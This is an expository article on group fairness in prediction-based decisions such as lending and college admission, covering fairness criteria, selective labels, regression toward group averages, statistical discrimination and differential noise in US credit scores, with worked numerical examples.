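# Group fairness when decisions rest on predicted outcomes and many outcomes are never observed

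## Deciding before the outcome is known

Group fairness is a field of research on whether decisions about people treat social groups, such as women and men or people of different races, equally on average. The question is hardest when the decision depends on something not yet known. A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, a college whether an applicant will do well in its courses, and a court whether a defendant will return for trial. They have to act on predictions, which now often come from statistical models. Prediction errors that look random from one person to the next can still fall more heavily on one group than on another, and the damage is hard to measure afterwards because nobody finds out whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

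### The parts of a decision

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) set out the usual notation for such decisions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, with lending as one of their two main cases. The letter X stands for the personal data that the decision-maker holds at the time. For a bank, this includes income, existing debts and the applicant's record of paying bills on time. For a college, it is entrance test results, school grades and the rest of the application file.

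A stands for the applicant's group, for instance gender or race. The bank may leave A out of its model, but this changes less than one might expect because the model can often reconstruct A from X. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. A visit to one such site reveals almost nothing about a person's gender, but a browsing history with many of them reveals it fairly accurately.

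The outcome, Y, is what the decision-maker wants to know. Y = 1 if the applicant would repay the loan if it were granted, or would succeed at the college if admitted, and Y = 0 if not. A person with Y = 1 is "qualified", meaning only that they would have the good outcome if accepted, whether or not anyone ever observes it. The definition includes "if accepted" because the decision can affect the outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) defines a separate outcome for each possible decision about a person, only one of which is ever observed. In the paper's example, a child-welfare hotline, opening an investigation can itself change whether someone reports the family again.

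Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good outcome, which is rarely obvious. *Classification* analyses credit data published by the US Federal Reserve, in which a person's outcome counts as bad if they fell 90 days or more behind on at least one account, or acquired a new collection-agency account or public record item. Another lender might care only about how much money it eventually recovered. For colleges, Mitchell and colleagues warn against reducing the aims of higher education to admitted students' future grades, which are tempting to use because colleges have them on file.

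The score is the predicted outcome, which the model calculates from X and sometimes A. It is usually an estimate of P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that Y is 1 given that the applicant's data are x. A score of 0.9 means that, according to the model, about nine in ten applicants with such a record would repay, but it does not identify which ones. Even a perfect estimate of this probability, computed from unlimited data, would be the same for two applicants with identical records, one of whom will repay and one of whom will not.

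Some data predict outcomes much better than others. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) uses admissions files and transcripts from several of the most selective American colleges. Students with a perfect SAT score of 1600 had first-year averages 0.43 points higher (on a four-point scale) than students who scored 1200. Students with a perfect high school average had first-year averages only 0.1 points higher than students with a 3.2. A model trained on these records would give the SAT a lot of weight and high school grades very little.

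The cutoff is the score above which the decision-maker accepts people. A bank can calculate it from the cost of its two possible mistakes, lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would repay. Suppose, as *Classification* does for illustration, that a loan gone bad costs six times what a repaid loan earns. Lending to someone with score s then brings an expected gain of s × 1 − (1 − s) × 6, which is positive only when s is above 6/7, or about 0.86. If the two mistakes cost the same, the cutoff falls to 0.5. Real cutoffs can be cruder. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from US lenders, used to require a credit score of at least 620 in its automated underwriting system. Its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) announced that this rule would end for new loan files on 16 November 2025, and that applicants would instead have to meet a minimum standard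 on the company's own risk assessment, which draws on both the credit report and the loan application.

The last variable is the decision, D, with D = 1 for accepted and D = 0 for refused. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) argue in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that the score and the decision should be kept distinct. The interest rate and the bank's business strategy also affect who gets a loan, and one company may build the model while another uses it. Two banks with the same model and different cutoffs will refuse different people. Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore hold that "fair" and "unfair" properly describe the prediction and decision rule together, since a prediction that has no effect on people's lives cannot wrong them.

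### One wrong decision and a pattern of them

Because the score predicts an outcome that nobody has observed, some decisions will be wrong. In *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, Hertweck and Heitz (2021) give the examples of a bank that lends to someone who does not repay and a college that accepts a student who does not succeed. The opposite error is to refuse someone who would have repaid or graduated. Such a refusal can be serious for the person, but it is weak evidence about the procedure, since any procedure that works from partial information will sometimes refuse the wrong person.

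Hertweck and Heitz therefore look for systematic patterns rather than random mistakes, and call a decision system unfair if it "systematically disadvantages one group with respect to the other." They average some property of the decisions over the members of each group and compare the averages. Random errors cancel out because they go in different directions for different people. Systematic errors go in the same direction for much of a group, so they still affect its average. Whether an error counts as random in this sense depends on which people are averaged together.

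A credit model is meant to sort people, so different treatment is not unfair in itself. Although lending decisions are made about individuals, the textbook's next chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*, locates the unfairness in treatment that systematically disadvantages a social group. An employer who rejected every left-handed applicant would be acting arbitrarily, but left-handed people could go elsewhere. If handedness shut people out of jobs, credit and housing alike, it would begin to resemble race or gender, which have organised societies in this way. A separate line of work, individual fairness, drops groups and requires similar decisions for similar people, but deciding who is similar to whom is no easier.

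The choice of groups also affects which harms a fairness check can detect. Hertweck and Heitz note that comparing women with men cannot reveal unfair treatment of non-binary people, and that checking gender and race separately can miss harm to Black women in particular.

### A loan example

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups, H and L, apply to a bank for a loan. A larger share of group H would repay. The table shows what an all-seeing observer would know about the applicants, including whether those who were refused would have repaid.

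| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 600 | 300 |
| Accepted and repay | 540 | 270 |
| Accepted and default | 60 | 30 |
| Refused | 400 | 700 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 120 | 210 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 280 | 490 |
| Qualified in total | 660 | 480 |
| Unqualified in total | 340 | 520 |

The simplest score that could produce these numbers takes only two values, 0.9 and 0.3. The bank gives a score of 0.9 to 600 people in group H and 300 in group L, and 0.3 to everyone else. With a cutoff of 0.86, it accepts everyone who scores 0.9. In both groups, nine in ten people who score 0.9 repay, and three in ten of those who score 0.3 would have repaid if accepted. The score is therefore calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to.

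Each rate in the literature on group fairness is a fraction of two numbers from the table.

| Rate | Meaning | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Share of all applicants whom the bank accepts | 600/1,000 = 60% | 300/1,000 = 30% |
| Base rate | Share of all applicants who are qualified | 660/1,000 = 66% | 480/1,000 = 48% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of accepted people who are qualified | 540/600 = 90% | 270/300 = 90% |
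| Negative predictive value | Share of refused people who are not qualified | 280/400 = 70% | 490/700 = 70% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified people whom the bank accepts | 540/660 = 81.8% | 270/480 = 56.3% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified people whom the bank accepts | 60/340 = 17.6% | 30/520 = 5.8% |

The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate, so the bank refuses 18.2% of the qualified people in group H and 43.8% of those in group L. The positive outcome here is repayment. Many credit models instead count default as the positive outcome, which swaps false positives and false negatives, and *Classification* calls this a frequent source of confusion.

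The predictive values are the same in both groups, so an acceptance is equally reliable in each, and so is a refusal. But a qualified applicant from group L is more than twice as likely to be refused as a qualified applicant from group H, and an unqualified applicant from group H is about three times as likely to get a loan as an unqualified applicant from group L. Both gaps favour group H, at least if a loan is good for the person who gets it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that it may not be good for someone who cannot repay, since a default can hurt the borrower's credit score.

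### Whom to compare

Hertweck and Heitz explain this conflict by showing that every group measure involves a choice of whom to compare. An analyst first chooses the groups, then the part of the population within which to compare them, and then the property that should be equal. The only variables available are A, X, Y and D, and A already defines the groups, so there are few ways to choose that part of the population. Most measures in the literature fall into one of three families.

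Independence, also called statistical or demographic parity, requires that, among all applicants, those in group H and group L be equally likely to get a loan, that is, P(D = 1 | A = H) = P(D = 1 | A = L). Because it compares the share of each group that gets a loan, a group with twice as many applicants may receive twice as many loans. In the example the shares are 60% and 30%, so independence fails. A looser version compares only applicants who are alike in some part of X, such as the amount they want to borrow.

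Separation requires that the two groups be equally likely to get a loan among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. Formally, P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = H) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = L) for both y = 1 (repay) and y = 0 (default), which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The bank's decisions satisfy neither equality. Many researchers require only equal true positive rates, a weaker condition called equality of opportunity.

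Sufficiency requires that, among people who received the same decision, both groups have the same rate of positive outcomes: P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = H) = P(Y = 1 | D = d, A = L). The bank meets this requirement because, in both groups, 90% of accepted applicants repay and 30% of refused applicants would have repaid. Applied to scores instead of decisions, sufficiency is essentially calibration.

In principle, one could also compare the average of Y among everyone in each group, which is the base rate. Hertweck and Heitz leave it off their list because it describes the applicants rather than how the bank treated them.

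The split between the families also appears in real credit data. The Federal Reserve figures in *Classification* come from 2003 and cover 174,047 people in four racial or ethnic groups. At a given credit score, the groups had reasonably similar repayment records. But at the cutoffs that would maximise a lender's profit, with the six-to-one cost ratio, the true positive rate for Asian applicants was twice the rate for Black applicants.

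*Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) still sorts group measures into these families, and credits independence to Dwork and colleagues in 2012, separation to Hardt and colleagues in 2016 and sufficiency to Berk and colleagues in 2021. A related idea dates from the 1960s, when the psychologist Anne Cleary proposed that an entrance test is unbiased if adding a student's group to the test result does not improve the prediction of college grades. Sufficiency implies this condition. Friedman and colleagues ran a similar check and found that students from less advantaged backgrounds did not outperform more advantaged classmates with similar test results.

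Which comparison matters morally is a separate question and is still disputed. Mitchell and colleagues associate separation with the viewpoint of the people being judged, and sufficiency with that of the decision-maker, who knows the score but not the outcome. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) treats equal predictive values as the only formal test of a fair procedure. By that test, the bank in the example has done nothing unfair.

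### An outcome missing twice

On the day the bank decides, Y is unknown for all 2,000 applicants. The bank later learns Y for the 900 people who get loans, of whom 810 repay and 90 default. It never learns Y for the 1,100 people it refused, so nobody finds out that 330 of them would have repaid. Researchers call such records selective labels, because an earlier decision selected whose outcomes appear in them.

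The bank can therefore calculate only some of the rates from its own files. Acceptance rates need no outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out, and positive predictive values need only the outcomes of accepted people. Base rates, negative predictive values, true positive rates and false positive rates also depend on the outcomes of people the bank refused. The same limit applies to the college study, because only students who enrolled have a first-year average.

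Valdrighi and colleagues also distinguish two ways a refused person's outcome can be missing. It may exist but stay hidden, as with a refused applicant's ability to repay, which the bank never observes. Or it may never occur, because a person can repay a loan only after receiving one.

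## How random errors add up to a disadvantage for one group

The bank in the loan example refuses 44% of the qualified applicants in group L and 18% of those in group H. Missing records cannot explain this gap, because an observer who saw every outcome would find it too. The score is also calibrated, so it does not favour either group at any given value.

A person's error is their outcome minus their score. Someone in group L who scores 0.3 and would repay has an error of +0.7, so the score was too low. Someone with the same score who would default has an error of −0.3. Of the 700 people in group L who score 0.3, 210 would repay and 490 would default, so their errors add up to 210 × 0.7 − 490 × 0.3 = 0. The errors of the 300 people in group L who score 0.9 also cancel (270 × 0.1 − 30 × 0.9 = 0), and the same happens in group H.

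The errors no longer cancel when we average over only qualified people. They all have an outcome of 1, so all their scores are too low. In group H, 540 of the 660 qualified people score 0.9, and the average for all 660 is 0.79. In group L, only 270 of the 480 qualified people score 0.9, and the average for all 480 is 0.64. The score therefore underestimates qualified people by an average of 0.21 in group H and 0.36 in group L. It overestimates unqualified people by an average of 0.41 in group H and 0.33 in group L.

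### Regression toward the mean

Psychologists met the same problem in school testing. Kelley (1927), in *Interpretation of Educational Measurements*, wanted teachers to know how far they could trust a single test. Kelley defined a pupil's true score as the average of their scores on an infinite number of similar tests, so that one test score is the true score plus some good or bad luck. The reliability of a test is the correlation between scores on two similar versions of it. It is 1 if luck plays no part and 0 if the scores are nothing but luck. Kelley's estimate of the true score is

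estimated true score = reliability × test score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

One reading test in Kelley's book had a reliability of 0.75. If a pupil scores 90 on it in a class that averages 66, the estimate of the pupil's true score is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 66 = 84. It is below 90 because a class that averages 66 has more pupils with a true score of 84 than with a true score of 96, so among the pupils who scored 90, more had a lucky day than an unlucky one. Kelley called this tendency the principle of regression and credited Francis Galton with discovering it. By Kelley's figures, the adjustment cuts the typical error on this test from 7.7 points to 6.7.

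The formula estimates a pupil's true score from a test score. Pupils in the class whose true score is 84 have good luck as often as bad, so their test scores average 84. The formula then moves those scores toward the class average of 66, so their estimates average 0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 66 = 79.5, which is 4.5 points too low. But an estimate of 84 is right on average for the pupils who receive it. Both are true because the pupils who receive an estimate of 84 are mostly not the pupils whose true score is 84.

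Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, argues that Kelley's formula is inconsistent with classical test theory, though some textbooks treat it as a harmless refinement. In the classical theory, the raw test score is an unbiased measure of a person's true score. Kelley's estimate has a smaller error overall, but it is too high for people below the average and too low for people above it. It also depends on the average used. A pupil who scores 90 in a class that averages 50 gets an estimate of 80 instead of 84, and Brennan notes that in theory a person has as many estimates as they have subgroups. Pupils keep their rank order if a school regresses everyone toward one average, but the order will probably change if it regresses girls toward the girls' average and boys toward the boys' average.

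### The expected score of a person of known ability

Reich (2021), in *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information*, which the author last revised in October 2024, extends this reasoning from a single test to whatever data a decision-maker holds. Reich writes A for a person's ability and G for their group (Mitchell and colleagues use A for the group). For a loan, ability is the capacity to repay, on a continuous scale, and a person is qualified if A is above zero. The score S is E[A | X], the average ability of everyone whose data are X. Then

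A = S + ε,

where ε is the part of ability that the data miss. It averages zero among people with the same score, and it is uncorrelated with the score. The variance of ability is therefore the variance of S plus the variance of ε, which means that scores always vary less than ability does. In the loan example every outcome is 0 or 1, but the scores are 0.3 and 0.9.

What score should one expect for a person of ability a in group g? To get an exact answer, Reich assumes that S and ε follow normal distributions, and that the data account for the difference between the groups, so that each group's average score equals its average ability, μ_g. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one changes in a straight line with the other. The slope of the line is their covariance divided by the variance of the known quantity, which here is ability. Because ε is uncorrelated with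 S, the covariance of S and A is simply the variance of S. The slope is therefore

γ_g = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(ε)),

the share of the variance in the group's ability that the data explain. The line passes through the group's average, which gives

E[S | A = a, G = g] = (1 − γ_g)μ_g + γ_g a.

The expected score is a weighted average of the person's own ability and their group's average ability. Better data increases γ, the weight on the person's own ability, so the group average counts less.

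In Reich's main example, average ability is 0 in group H and −1 in group L, and both the score and the error have a variance of 1 in each group. The share of the variance in ability that the data explain, γ, is therefore 0.5. A person of ability 1 has an expected score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in group H and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 1 = 0 in group L. A member of group L would need an ability of 2 to have an expected score of 0.5. When γ is the same in both groups, the gap in expected score between equally able people is (1 − γ)(μ_H − μ_L) at every level of ability. It disappears only if the groups have the same average ability or the data predict ability perfectly.

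Regression toward group averages does not depend on the normal distributions, which only make the arithmetic easier. Reich proves without them that scores vary less than ability within each group and, where the data account for the group difference, centre on the group's own average. In the loan example, which has only two possible scores, qualified applicants from group L still score lower than those from group H.

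### The effect of the cutoff

In Reich's example, half of group H and 24% of group L are qualified. Reich compares cutoffs of +1 and −1. The table gives the exact acceptance rates at these cutoffs and two others.

| Cutoff | All applicants accepted, H | All applicants accepted, L | Qualified accepted, H | Qualified accepted, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| +1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 29.2% | 8.6% |
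| 0 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 97.5% | 88.0% |

At a cutoff of −1, a qualified member of group H is 1.1 times as likely to get in as a qualified member of group L. The ratio rises to 3.4 at a cutoff of +1 and about 8 at +2. Reich uses "cherry-picking market" for a high cutoff, where the decision-maker takes only the best prospects, and "lemon-dropping market" for a low cutoff, where the decision-maker aims to screen out the worst.

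The ratio of the groups' pass rates grows as the cutoff rises because few people in either group score far above what is expected for their ability. Among people of ability exactly 1, scores average 0.5 in group H and 0 in group L, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A cutoff of −1 is far below both averages, and 98% of these people in group H pass it, compared with 92% in group L. A cutoff of +1 is above both averages. Those in group H must score 0.5 above their average to pass, and 24% do, while those in group L must score 1 point above theirs, and 8% do.

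"Worst" here refers to the chance of getting in. In percentage points, the gap between qualified people in the two groups is largest near the middle, at 30 points for a cutoff of 0. If one compares refusal rates, the lenient cutoff looks worst, because at −1 the decision-maker refuses 12% of qualified people in group L, nearly five times the 2.5% refused in group H.

Part of the gap arises because qualified people in one group tend to be closer to the cutoff. In Reich's example, the average ability of qualified people is 1.13 in group H and 0.83 in group L, so more of group L's qualified members are borderline cases, which any imperfect procedure often gets wrong. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) isolates this effect with a test that treats equally able people identically. Suppose that everyone is qualified and has an ability of either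 1 or 2. In group L, 80% have an ability of 1, compared with 20% in group H. In both groups, the test wrongly fails 16% of people with an ability of 1 and 2% of people with an ability of 2, so it fails 13% of group L and 5% of group H overall. The paper describes this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that is absent from every subgroup appears in the total.

Selective institutions may have a further difficulty, because γ depends on the people in the pool as well as on the test. Borsboom and colleagues put the reliability of SAT scores at over 0.80, and often over 0.90, in the general population. But students know roughly what scores a university expects, so applicants to the same university tend to have similar scores, and the reliability among them may be considerably lower. If applicants from different groups also have similar scores, however, the difference between the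 group averages will be smaller too.

### Statistical discrimination in hiring

In *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972), Edmund Phelps described employers who cannot observe a worker's skill and instead set wages using a test score and the worker's race or sex. Aigner and Cain (1974), in *A Statistical Theory of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, divide Phelps's argument into two cases. In one, the test is equally reliable for Black and white workers but average skill is lower among Black workers, which Phelps attributed to social disadvantage. In the other, the test predicts skill better for one group than for the other.

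*Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) considers a test that is equally reliable for both groups. Competition leads employers to pay each worker according to their expected skill, which is Kelley's estimate with the racial group in place of the school class. A Black worker therefore earns less than a white worker with the same test score. Aigner and Cain did not count this as economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. If employers paid the two workers the same, they argued, white workers would earn less than their productivity.

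Aigner and Cain then compared workers by skill instead of test score. The expected wage of a worker with skill q is (1 − γ)α + γq, where α is the group's average skill. This is Reich's formula with different symbols. Because the average is assumed to be lower for Black workers, a Black worker at any level of skill expects to earn less than an equally skilled white worker. Aigner and Cain called this an apparent paradox and traced it to imperfect information combined with the assumed difference in averages. They attributed that difference to unequal schooling and training before workers enter the labour market, but still found the resulting inequality "profoundly disturbing." They expected the inequality to shrink as employers learn more about their workers and γ rises.

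Aigner and Cain also doubted that equal reliability and unequal averages would often occur together. If white workers have higher average skill because they had better access to training, there is no particular reason to expect skill to vary by the same amount in both groups, and γ depends on that variation. Their doubt concerns the exact size of the gap, since the groups' lines need not be parallel. The example with equal γ is best read as the simplest case. It shows that a difference in averages is enough to produce a gap even when the data are equally good for both groups.

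### Why deleting the group variable does not help

An obvious objection to paying people Kelley's estimate is that it marks individuals down for their group's average. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, accepts the use of group information when a test is a measurement, as in medical diagnosis, but not when it is a contest for places. It would be wrong to prefer one of two applicants with the same score because that applicant's mother had more education. The natural remedy is to remove group membership from the data.

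Ignoring the group helps group L considerably in the labour-market model. Suppose the employer in Reich's example has only a test score and the worker's group, and the score equals ability plus luck with a variance of 2, which gives the same γ of 0.5. An employer who uses the group and hires at an estimated ability of +1 requires a score of 2 from group H and 3 from group L. If the employer ignores the group and requires a 2 from everyone, equally able people have equal chances. The share of qualified people in group L who are hired rises from 8.6% to about 23%, while the share in group H stays at 29.2%. The remaining gap comes from group L's borderline cases. It is similar in size to the gaps in simulations by Borsboom and colleagues, who set the groups' average abilities one standard deviation apart and selected the top 5% or 25%. In those simulations, qualified members of the weaker group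 were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to pass.

A lender usually has much more than one test. Reich argues that income, assets and debts often differ between groups for the same reasons that repayment does, and in that case the group variable adds nothing to the prediction. Formally, E[A | X] = E[A | X, G], so deleting G changes nobody's score. In the loan example, the score is calibrated, so a bank that added the group to its model would give everyone the same score as before and refuse the same people.

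Reich shows that even if the data account for only part of the difference between groups, the groups' average scores differ, though these averages may not equal the groups' average abilities. Both groups receive the same distribution of scores only when the data are unrelated to group membership. A lender could try to equalize the distributions by deleting every variable that differs between groups, but it would lose much of the information that distinguishes people who repay from people who do not.

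In Aigner and Cain's older work, the disparity arises only if the employer takes the worker's race into account. Reich shows that it can also arise when a lender uses ordinary financial data and never sees the applicant's group, and calls this the "disparate impact of uncertainty." The pattern also appears in US survey data, where scores that Reich calculated from people's assets, debts and income gave less-educated people lower true positive rates at every cutoff. Reich also proves that a decision-maker can remove the disparity only by accepting more members of group L relative to their share of the qualified, or by predicting their outcomes more accurately.

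### How a biased test differs

Equally able people can also be accepted at different rates because a test measures one group wrongly. In models by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) and by Emelianov and colleagues (2020), the groups have the same distribution of ability, but the decision-maker underrates one group or measures its ability with more or less noise than the other's. In Reich's model, by contrast, the groups' average abilities differ and the measurement is unbiased. Ability in this model means what a person can do at the time of the decision, so it includes the effects of past disadvantage. Someone from an underfunded school may be less prepared for college, and someone without access to well-paid jobs may be less able to repay a loan.

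The two problems call for different corrections. Suppose that both groups have the same average ability and a test takes one point off everybody in group L. An employer who knows this can fully correct the error by adding the point back. Aigner and Cain considered this kind of constant error and set it aside as inconsequential, since it does not make the test any less reliable. Now suppose that the lender in Reich's example added half a point to every score in group L. People of ability 1 would then have an expected score of 0.5 in both groups. But members of group L with an adjusted score of 0.5 would have an average ability of 0, half a point less than members of group H with the same score. The adjustment makes the score fair to people of equal ability, but the score is no longer calibrated, as it was before the adjustment.

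Outcome data can help distinguish a biased test from regression toward group averages. If a test underrates group L, its members should do better than members of group H with the same score. Friedman and colleagues found no such pattern among enrolled students, which is evidence against SAT bias at the colleges they studied. The result is compatible with regression toward group averages, because under regression people with the same score do equally well whichever group they belong to.

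Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such data, depending on which quantity they held fixed. Borsboom and colleagues describe a common finding that minority students get lower college grades than a formula fitted to the majority predicts from their test scores. Some researchers read this as bias against the majority. But among students with the same college grades, minority students may have lower test scores, which looks like bias against the minority. Borsboom and colleagues would therefore judge a test by whether equally able people get the same distribution of scores. When groups differ in average ability, a test that meets this standard will almost never predict equally well for both groups. Borsboom and colleagues point out that one way to make it do so is to add questions biased against the lower-scoring group.

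## Groups whose outcomes are harder to predict

The gap in Reich's model comes from a difference in average ability, and the data are equally informative about both groups. Groups with the same average ability can also fare differently if the decision-maker has less informative data about one of them.

Suppose the bank in the loan example receives another 1,000 applications from a third group, T, whose members have short credit histories. In group T, 660 people would repay, as in group H. But the bank can't tell them apart from the 340 who would default using the data it has, so it gives all 1,000 a score of 0.66. The score is still calibrated, because 66% of the people who receive it would repay. With a cutoff of 0.86, the bank accepts 600 people from group H and nobody from group T. If defaults cost the bank less and the cutoff fell to 0.5 as a result, it would accept everyone in group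 T and still only 600 people from group H.

### Equal ability, unequal information

The effect is less extreme when the data contain some information about everyone. Suppose ability has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 in both group W and group P. The score explains 80% of that variance in group W, which is well measured, and 20% in group P, which is poorly measured. Scores average 0 in both groups, but their variance is 1.6 in group W and 0.4 in group P. A cutoff of +1 is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above the average score in group W and 1.6 above it in group P.

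The table gives the share of each group that the decision-maker accepts. As before, people are qualified if their ability is above 0, so the base rate is 50% in both groups.

| Cutoff | All applicants, W | All applicants, P | Qualified, W | Qualified, P | Unqualified, W | Unqualified, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 21% | 6% | 42% | 10% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 85% | 65% | 15% | 35% |
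| −1 | 79% | 94% | 99% | 98% | 58% | 90% |

Group P is at a disadvantage when the decision-maker accepts few people and at an advantage when the decision-maker accepts most. At a cutoff of −1, nearly all qualified people in every group are accepted, so the additional acceptances in group P go to people who are not qualified.

When both averages are 0, a person's expected score is γ times their ability. Someone of ability 2 has an expected score of 1.6 in group W and 0.4 in group P, and their chance of passing a cutoff of +1 is 86% in group W and 14% in group P. Someone of ability −2 has an expected score of −1.6 in group W and −0.4 in group P. Poor data therefore raise the expected scores of the least able members of group P as much as they lower those of the most able.

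All this assumes that the score is a best prediction, which stays near the average when the data are poor. A decision-maker who uses noisy measurements without adjusting for the noise gets the opposite result. Suppose each applicant's test result is ability plus luck, and luck has a variance of 0.5 in group W and 8 in group P, which gives the same 80% and 20%. If everyone needs a raw result of +1, 26% of group W and 38% of group P pass, because luck raises many people in group P above the bar. Those who pass have an average ability of 1.57 in group W and 0.64 in group P. If the bar is −1, 74% of group W and 62% of group P pass.

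*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), by Emelianov and colleagues, gives the general rule for a selector who ignores group membership. Choosing fewer than half of the candidates under-represents the group with the more precise estimates, and choosing more than half under-represents the other group. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) contrasts this selector with an evaluator who shrinks each score toward the mean and admits too few people from the noisier group when the bar is high. Credit models are closer to this evaluator because their builders fit them to repayment records, but only to the extent that an applicant's file contains information about how unreliable it is.

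### Noise in American credit scores

The most detailed evidence that data quality differs between groups comes from US mortgages. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised consumers to property records, information on lenders and a marketing database. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, combined all minority groups into one category, and classed the quarter of applicants with the lowest estimated incomes as low-income. They examined VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial credit score.

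Refused mortgage applicants have no mortgage to default on, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether applicants fell 90 days or more behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. About nine in ten refused applicants had some other credit product. Falling behind on other debts is an imperfect substitute for mortgage default. Among people who got a mortgage, 42% of those who fell 90 days behind on another loan also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with 4% of those who did not. But about two-thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgage had not fallen 90 days behind on any other loan.

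Their main measure of accuracy, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better credit score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. It is 0.5 for a worthless score and 1 for a perfect one. AUC was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for non-minority applicants. It was 0.787 for low-income applicants, 9% lower than the 0.868 for everyone else.

A poor model or poor data could cause such a shortfall. To test whether the model was the cause, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, with up to 219 variables from each credit report. The most accurate one had a higher AUC than VantageScore for both groups, at 0.840 for minority applicants and 0.887 for others. The gap of 0.047 was only slightly smaller than VantageScore's 0.055 on the same test data. Training a separate model for each group left a gap of 0.048, and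 giving the groups equal weight in the training data left 0.046. The lower accuracy for minority borrowers therefore does not come from leaving race out of credit models, as US law requires.

Differences in credit files explain more of the gap in predictive accuracy. Predictions are weaker for people with thin files, meaning few accounts or a short history. AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. It was also 0.72 for people with a serious past default, compared with 0.82 for people with clean records. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and also about twice as likely to have a serious past default. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), a summary for general readers, adds that one or two old missed payments can do disproportionate damage in a thin file.

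Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' credit files into nine types. Differences in how common each type was accounted for 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants. Most of the rest came from people with clean files, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a disadvantaged group. Adding records of payday loans did not help. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes play a part, and a credit file does not show whether someone will later lose their job.

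### What equal precision would change

To estimate the harm done by the noise, Blattner and Nelson modeled a lender who combines the credit score with other information. They measured the risk of borderline applicants using the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which US regulators regularly examine whether banks serve their local communities, including poorer areas. Banks lend more freely in those areas around the time of an examination, and the extra loans go to applicants they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If a bank's information were worthless, these marginal borrowers would default as often as its average borrower, so a larger gap between the two default rates means the bank has better information. The marginal and average default rates were 6.9% and 5.5% for minority borrowers, and 6.3% and 4.2% for non-minority borrowers.

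In the model fitted to these and other figures, the standard deviation of the random error in credit scores is 2.2 times higher for minority applicants. Blattner and Nelson then asked what would happen if minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's.

| | Minority, now | Minority, equal precision | Non-minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 54.5% |
| Share of refused applicants whom a fully informed lender would accept | 9.7% | 6.0% | 2.7–3.2% |
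| Share of accepted applicants whom a fully informed lender would refuse | 14.1% | 5.1% | 2.7–3.2% |

In *How Costly is Noise?*, making credit scores equally precise for minority and other applicants cuts the gap in their approval rates from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. The rest of the gap remains because the model also gives minority applicants a higher average risk of default, which equal precision does not change. The abstract describes the gap as halved for disadvantaged groups generally, but the detailed results support this only for minority applicants. For low-income applicants, the gap shrinks from 17.8 to 17.0 points. By the model's estimate, their credit scores are only slightly noisier, so removing the difference changes little, and the examination data on them are also statistically weaker.

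The halving also depends on the model's assumption that lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and discount them accordingly. US lenders are not allowed to use race in this way, though they can see how much credit history an applicant has. If lenders did not adjust for the noise, more precise scores could reduce approvals for a group in which they accept fewer than half of applicants, as the raw test results in groups W and P illustrate.

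### Later evidence, and how many people have thin files

Newer data, which cover more people, point more to the first mechanism, regression toward unequal averages, than to unequal information. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit-bureau and census records and found that by age 25, credit scores differ widely by race, class and hometown. They attribute these gaps mainly to differences in missed payments that appear in young adulthood.

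*Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) describes results for more than 25 million people. Among people with a credit score of 650, Black consumers were 14 percentage points more likely than white consumers to fall seriously behind on a debt within four years. Yet among 25-year-olds who had never missed a payment and did not miss one later, Black consumers scored over 30 points lower. The researchers trace both patterns to the information in credit files rather than to any one scoring formula. Recalibrating the score for each group would remove the first disparity by lowering Black consumers' scores at 650, which would hurt those who always pay.

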